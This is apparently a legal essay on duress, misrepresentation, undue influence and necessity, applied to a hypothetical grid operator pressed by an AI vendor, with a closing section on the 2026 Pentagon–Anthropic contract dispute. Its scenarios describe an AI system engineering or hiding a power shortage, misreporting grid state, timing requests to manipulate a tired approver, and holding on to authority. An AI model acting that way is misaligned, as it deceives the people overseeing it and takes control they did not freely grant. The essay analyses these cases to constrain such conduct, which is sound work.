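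### The American Restatement

American courts often follow the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, the American Law Institute's summary of the law. It separates cases in which nobody agreed from those in which someone agreed under pressure. Under Section 174, physical compulsion, such as forcing someone's hand to sign, produces no contract. RVCC's textbook chapter *Real Assent* also puts threats of bodily harm under this heading, but the section covers only a person who doesn't intend to do the act. Someone who signs at gunpoint does intend to sign, as Gilbert argued about Betty, so the better reading is that such a contract is voidable.

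Section 175 makes a contract voidable if an improper threat induced it and left the victim no reasonable alternative. Section 176 defines an improper threat in two lists. The first covers threats that are improper regardless of the contract's terms: threats of a crime or a tort (a civil wrong such as trespass), of criminal prosecution, of a lawsuit in bad faith, or of a breach of the duty of good faith under an existing contract with the victim. English law has no general duty of good faith in contract, which is one reason Lord Hodge took little guidance from the Restatement.

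The threats in the second list are improper only if the resulting exchange is also unfair. One entry covers threats to do something that would hurt the victim without much benefit to the person making the threat, and another covers other threats to use power for illegitimate ends. The entry most relevant to engineered necessity covers threats made significantly more effective by prior unfair dealing. The Restatement's illustration is a seller who misleads a regular customer into expecting the usual price, waits until it is too late to buy elsewhere, and then demands far more. A system that detects a shortage at noon and reports it at midnight takes away the director's alternatives in much the same way.

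This rule reaches variant D more directly than either English test. It doesn't require that the victim gave up an existing claim or that the earlier conduct was illegal. The operator would have to show that 90 days of authority was an unfair exchange for the vendor's help, which shouldn't be too difficult if the shortage lasted one night. Even the battery owner might be at risk if it had led the operator to count on its power. The Alaska Supreme Court took a similar approach in *Totem Marine v Alyeska Pipeline* (1978), which Kiener and Patterson cite. A company withheld payment from a contractor it knew was in severe financial trouble, which the company itself had caused. The court treated this as improper pressure.

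Times Travel might also have done better in America. Years of unpaid commission could count as prior unfair dealing, although the airline's honest belief would count against that. Elhauge's test also supports Times Travel, because under it a court considers only whether the threatened action would have happened if threats had been impossible. The trial judge's finding about the purpose of the notice suggests that the airline wouldn't have cut off its agents if there had been no claims to extinguish. The test doesn't depend on what the airline believed about its debts, and Elhauge argues that a purely predictive test is clearer than "bad faith". But a court must still decide what a company would have done in a situation that never arose.

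### Threats from third parties

The Restatement has a separate rule for threats by someone outside the contract. The victim can normally cancel, but not if the other party acted in good faith, had no reason to know of the duress, and either gave something of value or relied substantially on the contract. An innocent party who has not yet paid or begun work can therefore lose the contract.

English law also considers whether the other party knew about the pressure or deception, or should have found out. The House of Lords applied this to family guarantees in *Royal Bank of Scotland v Etridge* (2001). If a wife guarantees her husband's business debts, the bank must allow for the possibility that he pressured or misled her. It can protect itself by taking reasonable steps to make sure she understands the risk, usually by having a solicitor advise her.

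In variant E, the attacker causes a shortage but demands nothing from the director. Contract law then treats the shortage like the storm. Kiener and Patterson describe *Zuckerman v Metropolitan Museum of Art* (2018), in which a Jewish couple had sold a Picasso painting in 1938 to help them escape Fascist Italy. A federal court accepted that terrible circumstances had driven the sale, but found no duress because the buyers hadn't caused them. By this reasoning, the agreement with the innocent vendor binds the operator in variant E.

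If the attacker did demand the director's signature, the result would depend on what the vendor knew and did. If the vendor knew nothing of the demand and spent the night supplying equipment and engineers, it gave value in good faith and could hold the operator to all 90 days under the American rule. This rule favors the vendor more than the moral argument from Millum's $500 example, under which the vendor would have to give up the remaining weeks once it learned the truth. Contract law protects the vendor's reliance because businesses couldn't trust signed documents if a stranger's secret threat could undo them. That reason is weaker for a permission the vendor can give up with little loss than for equipment it has already installed.

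If a vendor's own AI system made the threat, the vendor would have trouble arguing that the system was a third party. Software isn't a legal person, and a court would probably treat the system as the vendor's instrument. It would be less clear whose instrument the system was if the operator had configured it and chosen its goals.

### Losing the right to cancel

A party can lose the right to cancel a contract even if the duress was plain, because delay can amount to ratification, which contract lawyers usually call affirmation. In *North Ocean Shipping v Hyundai* (1979), a shipyard demanded an extra 10% for a tanker, and the buyers paid because they urgently needed the ship for a profitable charter. The court found economic duress but refused to return the money because the buyers waited about eight months after delivery to make a claim. A Canadian employee lost for a similar reason in *Stott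 v Merit Investment*, a case the UK Supreme Court mentions. His manager had made him sign an agreement to cover a client's debt without time to consult a lawyer, but he later behaved as though the agreement was valid.

Ting used the same argument against the liquidators, who waited more than three years before challenging their promises. The Privy Council rejected it because the liquidators had done nothing to make Ting think they accepted the agreement, and it wasn't unfair of them to act only after they found evidence that he had taken large sums from Akai. The length of the delay therefore matters less than what the victim knew and what the other side could reasonably infer.

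The operator's safest course is to object in writing as soon as the emergency ends. If it keeps using the system under the 90-day document without comment, the vendor can argue that the operator has accepted the arrangement. Time shouldn't count against the operator while the vendor still controls the reserves and could repeat the threat. In cases of fraud, time generally doesn't count against the victim until they discover the deception.

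Ting also argued that the settlement couldn't be cancelled because nobody could restore the situation that existed before it. The Privy Council replied that his misconduct had caused that situation, and that the proper comparison was with the position everyone would have been in if he had behaved honestly. On this view, a vendor couldn't defeat cancellation by insisting that the operator first recreate the shortage, though the operator might still have to pay a fair price for power it received. The Privy Council also refused to let Ting rely on the settlement's very broad wording, since nobody can use duress to obtain a promise not to complain of duress. A clause in the 90-day document waiving all objections would fail for the same reason.

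### A need that is invented or hidden

Duress fits variant C badly. The shortage is invented, so the director could safely refuse, and nobody has made a threat.

Misrepresentation, a false statement of fact that induces someone to enter a contract, fits much better. It makes the contract voidable. The operator would need to show that the director relied on the report, but not that there was no alternative. It also wouldn't matter much that the director could have checked the reserves. In *Redgrave v Hurd* (1881), a solicitor who bought into a practice could cancel even though he had passed up a chance to examine papers that would have revealed its true income.

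In English law, even an honest misstatement can be grounds for cancelling a contract, although a court may award damages instead if there was no fraud. A faulty sensor in the vendor's system could therefore make the authority voidable even if no one engineered a need. This helps the operator when an AI system made the misstatement, because the operator doesn't have to prove what the system intended.

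Intent still matters for fraud, which brings heavier damages and removes the court's option to keep the contract in force. It is unclear whose state of mind counts. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a dispute over trades between computer programs, Singapore's Court of Appeal looked at what the programmer had known, because the programs carried out fixed instructions. That approach works less well when developers didn't instruct a model to lie and can't fully explain its behaviour. An operator might have to show that the vendor knew of the model's false reports and let them continue.

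The vendor in variant D says truthfully that power is short but doesn't mention that it drained the reserves. English law imposes no general duty to volunteer information in a negotiation. The Bermuda courts disagreed about this point in Ting's case. The chief justice thought that the liquidators could cancel the agreement because Ting had concealed his wrongdoing, while the appeal court held that he had no duty to confess it. The Privy Council decided the case on duress instead.

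Silence becomes misrepresentation when it makes a true statement misleading. In *Dimmock v Hallett* (1866), a seller described farms as let to tenants without saying that the tenants had given notice to leave. Likewise, a system that reports two power plants offline but omits three that are ready to start has probably misrepresented the state of the grid. A vendor that blames the shortage on the weather, or deletes the reserve records, has also done more than stay silent. The hardest case is a vendor that says nothing about the cause. A court might then find duress if it focuses on how the vendor created the pressure, even though the director didn't know the vendor was applying any.

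### Undue influence

Undue influence overlaps with duress, but its most distinctive form requires neither a threat nor a lie. In this form, one person gains influence over another, typically through trust, and takes unfair advantage of it. Courts may presume undue influence if the relationship was one of trust and the transaction calls for an explanation, as when an elderly client gives a house to an adviser. The stronger party must then show that the other decided freely, for example after independent advice.

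This doctrine could apply to variant F, in which the operator has followed the system's recommendations for years. If the vendor acts as an adviser and its system recommends that the director expand the system's authority, the director may agree out of habit and trust. An open-ended grant that mostly benefits the vendor calls for an explanation. But courts rarely find such a relationship of trust between two companies, which can usually hire their own advisers. The doctrine would more easily protect an individual who lets a trusted personal assistant take over a bank account.

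People inside a hierarchy may have less protection than one might expect. In a 2003 Privy Council case, a soldier in the British special forces had to sign a confidentiality agreement or return to his ordinary unit. He later claimed duress and undue influence, and both claims failed. The army could lawfully transfer him and had a legitimate reason to want secrecy. An employee told to approve an AI system or move to another department might also lose such a claim, even though most people would feel considerable pressure.

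English courts will also cancel an unconscionable bargain, in which one side knowingly exploits the other's serious weakness, such as illness or ignorance, to get oppressive terms. Unequal bargaining power isn't enough. Lord Burrows thought it conceivable that a company's very weak position could qualify, but almost all the successful claimants have been individuals. Under separate rules for rescues at sea, courts can reduce an extortionate price agreed in an emergency.

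### Faraoni's proposal for AI manipulation

An AI system might also manipulate someone without threats, lies or a relationship of trust. Faraoni (2024), in *A Contract Law Perspective on Manipulative Persuasive Technology*, argues that existing law does not cover this kind of influence. A system with a lot of data about a person can find patterns that no human would see, and adjust what it shows until the person wants to agree. Faraoni calls this computational manipulation. One form is the hypernudge, a nudge that a system tailors to an individual and keeps updating.

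Suppose the system learns that the director approves far more requests late in a shift and after reading about blackouts in other cities. It holds its request until 2 a.m. and places true reports of such blackouts near the top of the screen. The director sees accurate information, faces no penalty for refusing and sincerely wants to sign.

Faraoni compares English and Italian law, which mostly ignore a person's motive for making a contract. Courts look at what the parties appeared to agree to, and at recognised defects such as duress or mistake. Faraoni thinks motive should matter when an AI system has manipulated it, because people have a right to control their own thought processes. A contract produced by such manipulation would be "para-void", a status between void and voidable.

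Voidability may be too weak here, because someone who never notices the manipulation will never try to cancel the contract. But a category between void and voidable would create practical problems. In the grid example, controllers would need to know during the 90 days whether the system's orders had authority. The law would also have to settle who could challenge the contract, whether silence could make it binding, and what happened to people who had relied on it. These questions already have fairly clear, though different, answers for void and voidable contracts. If the difficulty is that victims don't notice the manipulation, it might be better to keep such contracts voidable and start the time limit only when victims discover it.

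A more basic objection is that ordinary selling also creates motives. Salespeople choose their moment, and advertisers study what makes customers buy. The law would need to distinguish the system's 2 a.m. request from a salesperson's well-timed call, and Faraoni's emphasis on hidden influence and computing power offers only a rough test. The evidence on persuasion also doesn't yet show that covert methods are especially powerful. In the study by Velez and colleagues, eight weeks of hidden argument changed opinions far less than one open conversation. But that chatbot wasn't trying to obtain a signature at a chosen moment, so the result is only weak evidence against Faraoni's concern. A narrower reform could focus on conduct that a court can verify, such as deliberately scheduling requests for when the approver is tired.

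### Approvals that are not contracts

The director's document may be a contract if the operator promises 90 days of authority in exchange for the vendor's help. Many approvals of AI systems involve no such exchange. A user who clicks "allow" may only be giving permission they can withdraw at any time. An operator that develops its own system may authorise it through an internal memo, with no other party to sue. A regulator's licence is an official decision. Courts review it under public law, asking whether the regulator had the power to grant it and used that power properly.

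An approver who can freely revoke a permission can stop the system without claiming duress. Duress matters mainly for what has already happened, such as whether the system's actions were authorised and who pays for the damage. It also matters if the vendor claims compensation for the weeks it loses.

Contract law also assumes that the parties can look after their own interests. The UK Supreme Court could tolerate the airline's pressure partly because the loss fell on a company that had chosen to depend on a single supplier. The people who would suffer from a bad grid approval made no such choice. They usually can't sue to cancel an agreement between the operator and the vendor, and the operator might affirm it for reasons unrelated to their safety. Businesses need to be able to rely on signed agreements, but this is a weaker reason to uphold a doubtful approval when strangers bear the risk.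 A rule for AI approvals could therefore reasonably be stricter on requesters than commercial contract law is.

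## Necessity: real, exploited and self-made emergencies

Duress and misrepresentation depend on what someone did or said to the approver. They give the operator little help in variant A, where the vendor did nothing to cause the storm but may still use it to get more authority than the emergency requires. The law of necessity deals with the emergency itself and has two separate uses. Necessity can justify an act the law would otherwise forbid, such as breaking into a cabin to survive a blizzard. It can also be a reason to undo a bargain made with someone in peril. In the grid example, justification could allow the system to operate switches tonight, while relief from the bargain could free the operator from the 90 days.

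### Rescue bargains at sea

Courts have mostly undone such bargains under the law of salvage, which rewards volunteers who save ships or cargo from danger at sea. One example is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Post v. Jones* (1857). In August 1849 the whaling ship Richmond ran onto rocks near the Bering Strait with a nearly full cargo. The crew got ashore, but the coast was barren and ice would close the sea within about three weeks. The nearest safe port was 5,000 miles away in Hawaii.

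Three other whalers soon arrived with space in their holds. The Richmond's captain told one of their captains to take what oil he wanted and leave with the Richmond's crew as soon as possible. Another captain would take oil only if there was an auction, so they held one at the wreck. One captain bid $1 a barrel and the others 75 cents, and the ship and its tackle went for $5. Nobody paid on the spot. There was more oil than all three ships could carry, so the bidders had no reason to outbid each other.

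The Richmond's owners sued for the value of their cargo, less a fair reward for the rescue, and at first they lost. In *Jones v. The Richmond*, the federal District Court in New York found that the captain had acted honestly and that the only alternative was a total loss. It also thought the buyers would never have carried the oil for an uncertain salvage award, because they could have filled their ships with their own catch in three or four days. By the court's figures, two of the buyers had paid about $1,000 for their oil, and their full cargoes, including their own catch, later sold for almost $50,000.

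The Supreme Court held the sale invalid because one side had "absolute power, and the other no choice but submission". It rejected the argument that a low price was better than nothing, since that argument would justify every sale to a rescuer. A vendor makes the same argument if it says the director was better off signing than facing a blackout.

The captain was also dealing with other people's property, much as the director is with the operator's control of the grid. The Court accepted that absolute necessity can give a captain the power to sell the cargo, but only where a market has competing buyers. He couldn't use that power to pay whatever price his rescuers named. Similarly, an emergency might widen a director's powers enough to save the grid without letting the director give away three months of control over it.

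The Court still gave the rescuers half the property they had saved, as of its arrival in the Sandwich Islands, and freight for carrying the owners' half on to New York. When the case returned to the Circuit Court, in *The Richmond* (1857), the owners also received interest on their share.

English courts reached similar results. In *The Medina* (1876), 550 pilgrims were stranded on a rock that rose six feet above the Red Sea. A passing ship refused to take them to Jeddah for less than £4,000, and their captain agreed. The court set the agreement aside and awarded £1,800. In *The Port Caledonia and the Anna* (1903), two ships were sheltering from bad weather when one dragged its anchors and drifted towards the other. A tug's captain demanded "£1,000 or no rope". The ship's captain accepted, but the court cut the payment to £200.

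### A fair price instead of nothing

The courts could have punished these rescuers by refusing them any payment, but then the next ship to pass a wreck would have less reason to stop. Salvage law exists largely to encourage rescue. *Laying the Mark to Port and Starboard* (Lennox-King, 2007) notes that even a rescuer who acts purely for money can earn a reward. It would also be unfair for the owners to keep all the value they had received without paying for it. The Supreme Court thought commerce would benefit if rescuers trusted courts to reward them generously. Rescuers gain little by haggling while a ship sinks if a court will cut an extortionate price and guarantee a fair one.

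Most salvors now work under Lloyd's Open Form, a standard contract under which arbitrators in London set the reward after the rescue, so work can start at once without agreement on a price. A grid operator and a vendor could similarly agree in advance that help in an emergency earns a payment but no new authority, with a third party setting the amount afterwards.

Desperation alone doesn't invalidate a salvage bargain, because almost every ship in danger is desperate. In *The Rialto* (1891), which Lennox-King discusses, the judge looked for an exorbitant price as well as an unequal position. Rescuers who exaggerate the danger can hurt their own case. In *Spreckels v. The Jessomene* (1891), a tug's captain refused to help for less than $12,000 and threatened to abandon the ship. The tug's owners described the danger as extreme. The court reasoned that if they were right, the ship's captain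 had agreed under compulsion and the price didn't bind him.

This approach does not require the rescuer to have caused the danger or made an illegitimate threat, so it is more useful than economic duress against someone who merely exploits an emergency. When the container ship Rena ran aground off New Zealand in 2011, its salvors urgently needed a tanker to remove its oil. They hired the only suitable one under protest, at $200,000 a day.

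Sullivan (2015) explains in *Svitzer Salvage v Z Energy Limited and Another* that the salvors' claim of contractual duress failed because the pressure came from several sources, including an approaching storm, and the tanker's owner had stayed open to negotiation. The court left the salvage arguments for a full hearing, partly because a hasty ruling might discourage future rescuers. Sullivan thinks the price would probably have counted as exorbitant, since the tanker was unlikely to earn more than $30,000 a day under its long-term charter.

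The Salvage Convention of 1989 lets a court change or annul a contract if someone accepted unfair terms under the influence of danger, or if the payment is far too large for the service. It also lets a court reduce or refuse the reward of a salvor whose own fault made the rescue necessary, so someone who caused a shipwreck in order to sell the rescue could receive nothing.

These salvage rules are a useful model for variant A, though no court would apply them directly to a power grid. The House of Lords refused in 1988 to extend salvage even to the inland waters of the Thames. If the vendor demanded 90 days of authority for one night's help, a court following the salvage approach would award it generous payment for the night and cancel its authority for the remaining weeks. In variant D the vendor would deserve less, and perhaps nothing.

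The analogy is imperfect because a court can replace £4,000 with £1,800, but authority over a grid has no market price. The closest equivalent is to grant only the authority the rescue needs and pay for everything else in money.

### Acts that an emergency permits

Necessity can justify an act even if nobody has agreed to anything. The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a template for state laws, includes a general version in section 3.02. It justifies conduct that a person believes is necessary to avoid a harm, provided that harm is greater than the one the law defining the offense aims to prevent. Because the test refers to the person's belief, it can protect the director in variant C, who acts on a false report of a shortage. But a director who was careless in judging the danger cannot use this defense if the charge requires only carelessness.

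Someone who causes damage through a justified act may still have to pay for it. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation* (1910), a ship stayed tied to a dock during a violent storm, and its crew replaced the ropes as they wore through. The Minnesota Supreme Court thought the crew had acted sensibly, but it made the ship's owner pay $500 for the damage to the dock. By the same reasoning, a vendor whose system properly cuts off a factory's supply to keep a hospital supplied might still have to compensate the factory.

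International law has stricter conditions. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, set them out in Article 25 of its articles on state responsibility (2001). A state may plead necessity for breaking an international obligation only if:

- breaking it is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril;
- doing so doesn't seriously impair an essential interest of the other states involved or of the international community;
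- the obligation itself doesn't exclude the plea; and
- the state has not contributed to the situation of necessity.

These conditions are written for governments, but they are also a good checklist for the control room. The "only way" condition is especially demanding because, according to the Commission, the plea fails if the state had other lawful means, even more expensive or less convenient ones. If the operator could get through the night by calling in off-duty controllers, or with short planned outages in districts without a hospital, it wouldn't need to let the system act alone.

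### How much contribution is too much

The condition about contribution prevents a state from benefiting from its own wrong. The International Court of Justice applied an earlier version of it in the *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* judgment of 1997. Hungary and Czechoslovakia had agreed in 1977 to build a system of dams on the Danube, but Hungary stopped work in 1989, arguing that the project threatened the environment. The Court found no grave and imminent peril. It added that even if there had been one, Hungary couldn't have relied on necessity, because it "had helped, by act or omission" to bring the situation about. Hungary had known of the environmental risks when it signed the treaty, and had sped up the work shortly before abandoning it.

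Diamond thinks the Court didn't make clear how these facts led to its conclusion (*The Impossibility of Noncontribution*, 2021). The Commission later said that a contribution must be "sufficiently substantial and not merely incidental or peripheral". That test still leaves judges a lot of discretion, since most governments have contributed something to any crisis they face.

Several tribunals considered the rule in cases arising from Argentina's economic collapse around 2001. The government had let foreign investors in gas companies charge customers in dollars, but it ended that arrangement when the peso collapsed. Two American investors, CMS and LG&E, brought claims under the same treaty. In 2005 the CMS tribunal held that government policies had contributed substantially to the crisis, and it rejected the plea of necessity. In 2006 the LG&E tribunal found no serious evidence that Argentina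 had contributed. It excused Argentina for about 17 months, relying mainly on an emergency clause in the treaty and using Article 25 as support.

| Award | Did Argentina's contribution defeat the plea? | Main reasoning on contribution |
|---|---|---|
| CMS (2005) | Yes | Failures of policy contributed substantially, despite shocks from abroad |
| LG&E (2006) | No | The investor had to prove a contribution and didn't |
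| Enron (2007) | Yes, but a committee annulled the award in 2010 | The tribunal relied on an economist's account of misguided policies |
| National Grid (2008) | Yes | Earlier policies prepared the ground, and conduct during the crisis made it worse |
| Impregilo (2011) | Yes | The contribution need not be intentional, and years of overspending were enough |
| Urbaser (2016) | No | The state must have aimed at the emergency or must have known it would follow |

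The awards disagree about the facts and the test. The committee that annulled the Enron award noted that Article 25, read literally, denies the necessity defence to any state that contributed to the emergency, even in a tiny and unforeseeable way. It criticised the tribunal for letting an economist's opinion settle a legal question without deciding what kind of fault counts. Diamond argues that the rule is unsound because, on current readings, a state could almost never satisfy it in a pandemic.

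The disagreement between Urbaser and Impregilo matters less when the necessity is engineered. A vendor that drains the reserves to obtain a signature has deliberately contributed to the emergency, so it would fail even the lenient Urbaser test. A vendor that let the reserves fall through neglect might pass that test but fail the one in Impregilo.

There is good reason to be stricter with the neglectful vendor than with a government. When a tribunal rejects a government's plea, a country in crisis has to pay for measures it took to protect its people. A vendor that can't rely on the shortage loses only authority it had no prior right to. But the vendor's contribution to the shortage should still have to be substantial, because otherwise the operator could use any minor maintenance failure to escape an agreement it had come to regret.

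### Judging the earlier act separately

The Model Penal Code is more graduated. Under section 3.02(2), someone who recklessly or negligently caused the emergency loses the defence only for offences that require no more than recklessness or negligence. Suppose a camper carelessly lets a fire escape, then burns down a stranger's empty cabin to keep the fire from reaching a village. The camper can still plead necessity to a charge of arson, which requires an intention to destroy the building, but not to a charge based on carelessness with fire.

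The subsection doesn't mention people who cause an emergency on purpose. Suppose the camper hated the cabin's owner and lit the fire to have an excuse for burning the cabin. The village still needs the firebreak, even though it seems outrageous to let the camper plead necessity. A law that forbids the camper to burn the cabin at that point would protect the cabin but leave the village exposed to the fire.

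In 1985, the American criminal law scholar Paul Robinson proposed judging the two acts separately. Burning the cabin was justified, since it was the best thing anyone could do once the fire was spreading. Neighbours may therefore lawfully help with the firebreak, even if they know who started the fire. But the camper is liable for lighting the fire, and the punishment depends on what the camper had in mind at the time. Because the camper intended the cabin to burn, the punishment can be the same as for any other arsonist. If the camper had only been careless, the liability would be for carelessness.

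One drawback is that the prosecution has to prove what the camper intended earlier, when there may have been no witnesses. A rule that removes the defence from anyone who caused the emergency is easier to apply. Another drawback is that the earlier act may have been lawful, as when the vendor with the battery sells its stored power elsewhere, and then there may be nothing to punish.

Despite these problems, Robinson's approach suits the control room well, because nobody has to know what caused the shortage before acting. The decision to let the system operate the switches can depend on the danger alone, and blame can be settled later.

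The difference from Article 25 is also smaller in practice, because tribunals usually hear these cases after the emergency, when the remaining question is who pays. The CMS tribunal ordered Argentina to pay about $133 million in damages, but it didn't make Argentina reverse its measures in the middle of the crisis. A rule that a vendor may not rely on a self-made emergency can likewise allow the rescue, as long as it makes the vendor pay for the damage and give up anything it gained.

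### Urgent action and lasting authority

The danger tonight is equally real in variants A and D, and the patients need the power regardless of who drained the reserves. Letting the system act alone is therefore justified in both if it is the only way to keep the hospitals supplied and isn't likely to cause greater harm.

This justification can't support 90 days of authority in either variant. In *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros*, the International Court of Justice similarly held that a successful plea of necessity excuses a state from performing a treaty only while the emergency lasts. The treaty remains in force, and the duty to perform it revives afterward. The LG&E tribunal likewise held Argentina to its obligations again once the tribunal considered the crisis over. By analogy, the rule that human controllers operate the switches applies again when the shortage ends.

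Any authority for the later weeks must therefore come from the director's signature. In variant A the signature is valid, because nobody coerced or deceived the director, and the operator may keep the arrangement or revoke it under its terms. If the vendor insisted on 90 days in return for one night's help, the salvage cases suggest a further ground for relief. In variant D the vendor can't use the shortage to justify the authority, because it caused the shortage. The vendor should also bear the cost of the emergency, including damage from switching that was justified at the time.

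The same shortage can be a good reason for the system to act and a bad reason for the vendor to keep its authority. A vendor might call this inconsistent, but the two conclusions concern different people. Acting protects the patients, who did nothing wrong, while the authority mainly benefits the vendor. Similarly, in *Post v. Jones* the danger justified taking the oil off the wreck but not letting the rescuers own it.

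Repetition is a more serious problem. If every shortage justifies a night of autonomous action, a vendor that controls the reserves could arrange a shortage every week and gradually get what it couldn't get in a single document. The "only way" condition helps because it applies again each time. After the first shortage, the operator has time to put someone else in charge of the reserves, keep more controllers on call, or buy power elsewhere. If it does none of these, it is partly responsible for later emergencies, although the hospital's patients still shouldn't suffer for that.

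### When the system cannot safely hand control back

Action and authority are harder to separate once the system has been running for a while. Suppose the operator discovers in week three that the vendor drained the reserves. By then the system has rerouted power across the region in patterns no controller has practised managing, and half the night shift has moved to other jobs. Switching the system off that afternoon might cause the blackout the director signed to prevent. The vendor can then argue that the emergency continues and that the system must keep its authority.

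The ships that took the Richmond's oil couldn't return it in the Arctic. They carried it 5,000 miles without owning it, and the Supreme Court treated the rescue as complete when they reached the first safe port. They were ordinary carriers of the owners' half of the oil from there to New York. For the grid, the equivalent of that port is the first point when people can take over from the AI system without serious danger. Until then, the system may do what is necessary to keep the power on, as a caretaker for the operator. It may not take on new functions, and the vendor earns at most a fair payment for the service.

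The operator can also return control in stages. Controllers might take back generator starts within a day and decisions to cut supply to districts within a week, while the system continues the second-by-second balancing that people find hardest. Each function needs its own assessment of whether autonomy is still the only way, since a general claim that handing back control is unsafe may obscure how much of it is easy. Someone other than the vendor should make these assessments, because the vendor gains from every week of delay and its system supplies most of the evidence.

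The vendor may also have caused the difficulty. If it rerouted the grid without keeping usable records, or encouraged the operator to reassign its controllers, it has contributed to a second emergency. The operator may still need the system for a while, but the vendor should pay for retraining and can't use the delay to justify extending its authority.

Sometimes the operator may have no safe way to stop using the system soon. If rebuilding a manual control room takes two years, the system will operate the grid long after the original 90 days, whatever a court decides about the signature. Cancelling the approval could still stop the vendor from widening the system's role or claiming compensation for its removal. It could also support an order to let the operator or another firm run the software, but it couldn't restore skills the operator has lost. The operator would have to choose between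 depending on the system for two years and ending that dependence sooner with some planned blackouts.

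## Government and competitive pressure on AI developers

The grid operator was under pressure from its vendor, but developers can also be pressured to permit more than they want to. In February 2026 the US government demanded that Anthropic let the military use Claude for any lawful purpose, and penalised the company when it refused. The dispute tests which kinds of pressure a government may legitimately use, but it can't show whether a coerced approval is void, because Anthropic never gave the approval the Pentagon requested. Competition also puts pressure on developers, and some have reserved the right to relax their safeguards if rivals go ahead without similar ones.

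### The demand for all lawful uses

Anthropic's terms for national security customers ruled out using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system identifies a target, decides that the conditions for attack are met and fires. The Pentagon accepted such limits for a time, and in July 2025 it included Anthropic in a $200 million AI contract.

The disagreement began that autumn, when the two sides discussed bringing Claude to GenAI.mil, an internal Pentagon platform. SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Pentagon can’t ban Anthropic’s AI models* (2026) reports that the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with wording that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all but two of them. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), it argued that Claude isn't safe for autonomous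 weapons and that the law on mass surveillance is out of date.

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to put similar wording into its AI contracts. An Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Press reports in the court record link the operation to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, but a senior Pentagon official wrote that the episode raised concerns that the company might disable its software.

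On February 24 Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until February 27 to accept. Amodei refused publicly on February 26. He listed three threats: to remove Claude from military systems, to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and to compel it under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct private industry. He pointed out that the last two were hard to reconcile, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential. He accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier and offered to help it switch.

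On February 27 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the supply chain label on social media and declared that no military contractor, supplier or partner could do business with the company. He made a formal determination on March 3. Three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

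### Two designations, two courts

Hegseth acted under two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge his decisions in different courts. One case went to Rita Lin, a federal trial judge in San Francisco. The other went to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, because Congress gave that court sole power to review decisions under the second statute.

| | Judge Lin, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
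|---|---|---|
| What the court reviewed | The label under 10 U.S.C. § 3252, the ban across federal agencies, and the order to contractors | The exclusion of Claude under 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of a 2018 law |
| Who must pose the risk | An adversary | Any person |
| Did the statute cover Anthropic? | No | Yes |
| Did the government punish speech? | Yes | No |
| Was the process fair? | No | Yes, because Anthropic could respond afterwards |
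| Result | Struck down | Upheld, 2–1 |

Lin's March 26 order suspending the measures left the Pentagon free to move to other AI providers, and so did her final ruling. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for protected speech and had not given it a proper chance to respond beforehand. She wrote that national security is "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics" (quoted in the Daily Journal). Popular AI (2026), in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, explains that she also thought § 3252 was aimed at sabotage and malicious tampering, not at a supplier that openly insists on contract terms. She called the order to contractors a "secondary boycott" because it covered business unrelated to the military.

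The majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) applied a broader definition. Section 4713 covers the risk that any person may "manipulate" a product to deny or disrupt its function. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that Anthropic does this when it trains Claude to decline certain tasks, however good its intentions. The statute also requires that no less intrusive measure be reasonably available. The judges accepted that Hegseth could make a clean break instead of examining every contractor's use of Claude.

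The statute normally requires notice before an exclusion, but Hegseth skipped it, citing urgency. The majority held that any error was harmless, because Anthropic received the Pentagon's reasons on March 19 and replied, and Hegseth refused to reconsider on June 3. On free speech, it found that Anthropic was excluded for refusing a contract term, not for its advocacy. The judges' evidence, set out in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), was that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without suffering for it, and that the Pentagon acted only when the negotiations failed.

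Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. In her view the surrounding words of the statute, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", limit "manipulate" to deceptive and subversive acts. She thought Congress did not mean the statute to cover a contractor that honestly enforces limits the government dislikes. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) also reports her warning that any company replacing Anthropic would have to "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated".

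The rulings conflict less than the headlines suggested. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower statute, and neither court thought Anthropic had a right to the Pentagon's business. But they disagreed about motive. Lin found direct evidence that Anthropic's speech had prompted the label, while the D.C. Circuit majority gave little weight to Hegseth's remarks about "sanctimonious rhetoric".

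On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the majority's reading gives the Secretary almost unlimited power over contractors, even without evidence of hostility. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the judges for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words point to different threats. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. The request was still pending in November, and the exclusion from defence contracts remained in force.

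### A buyer's choice or a punishment

The government argues first that a buyer is free to reject a seller's terms. A military answers to elected leaders for how it fights, and Hegseth objected that Anthropic's limits gave a private company a veto over operations. The D.C. Circuit majority agreed that balancing the risks of a new technology is up to the President and the Secretary. If Congress wants to forbid autonomous weapons, it can pass a law that binds every supplier.

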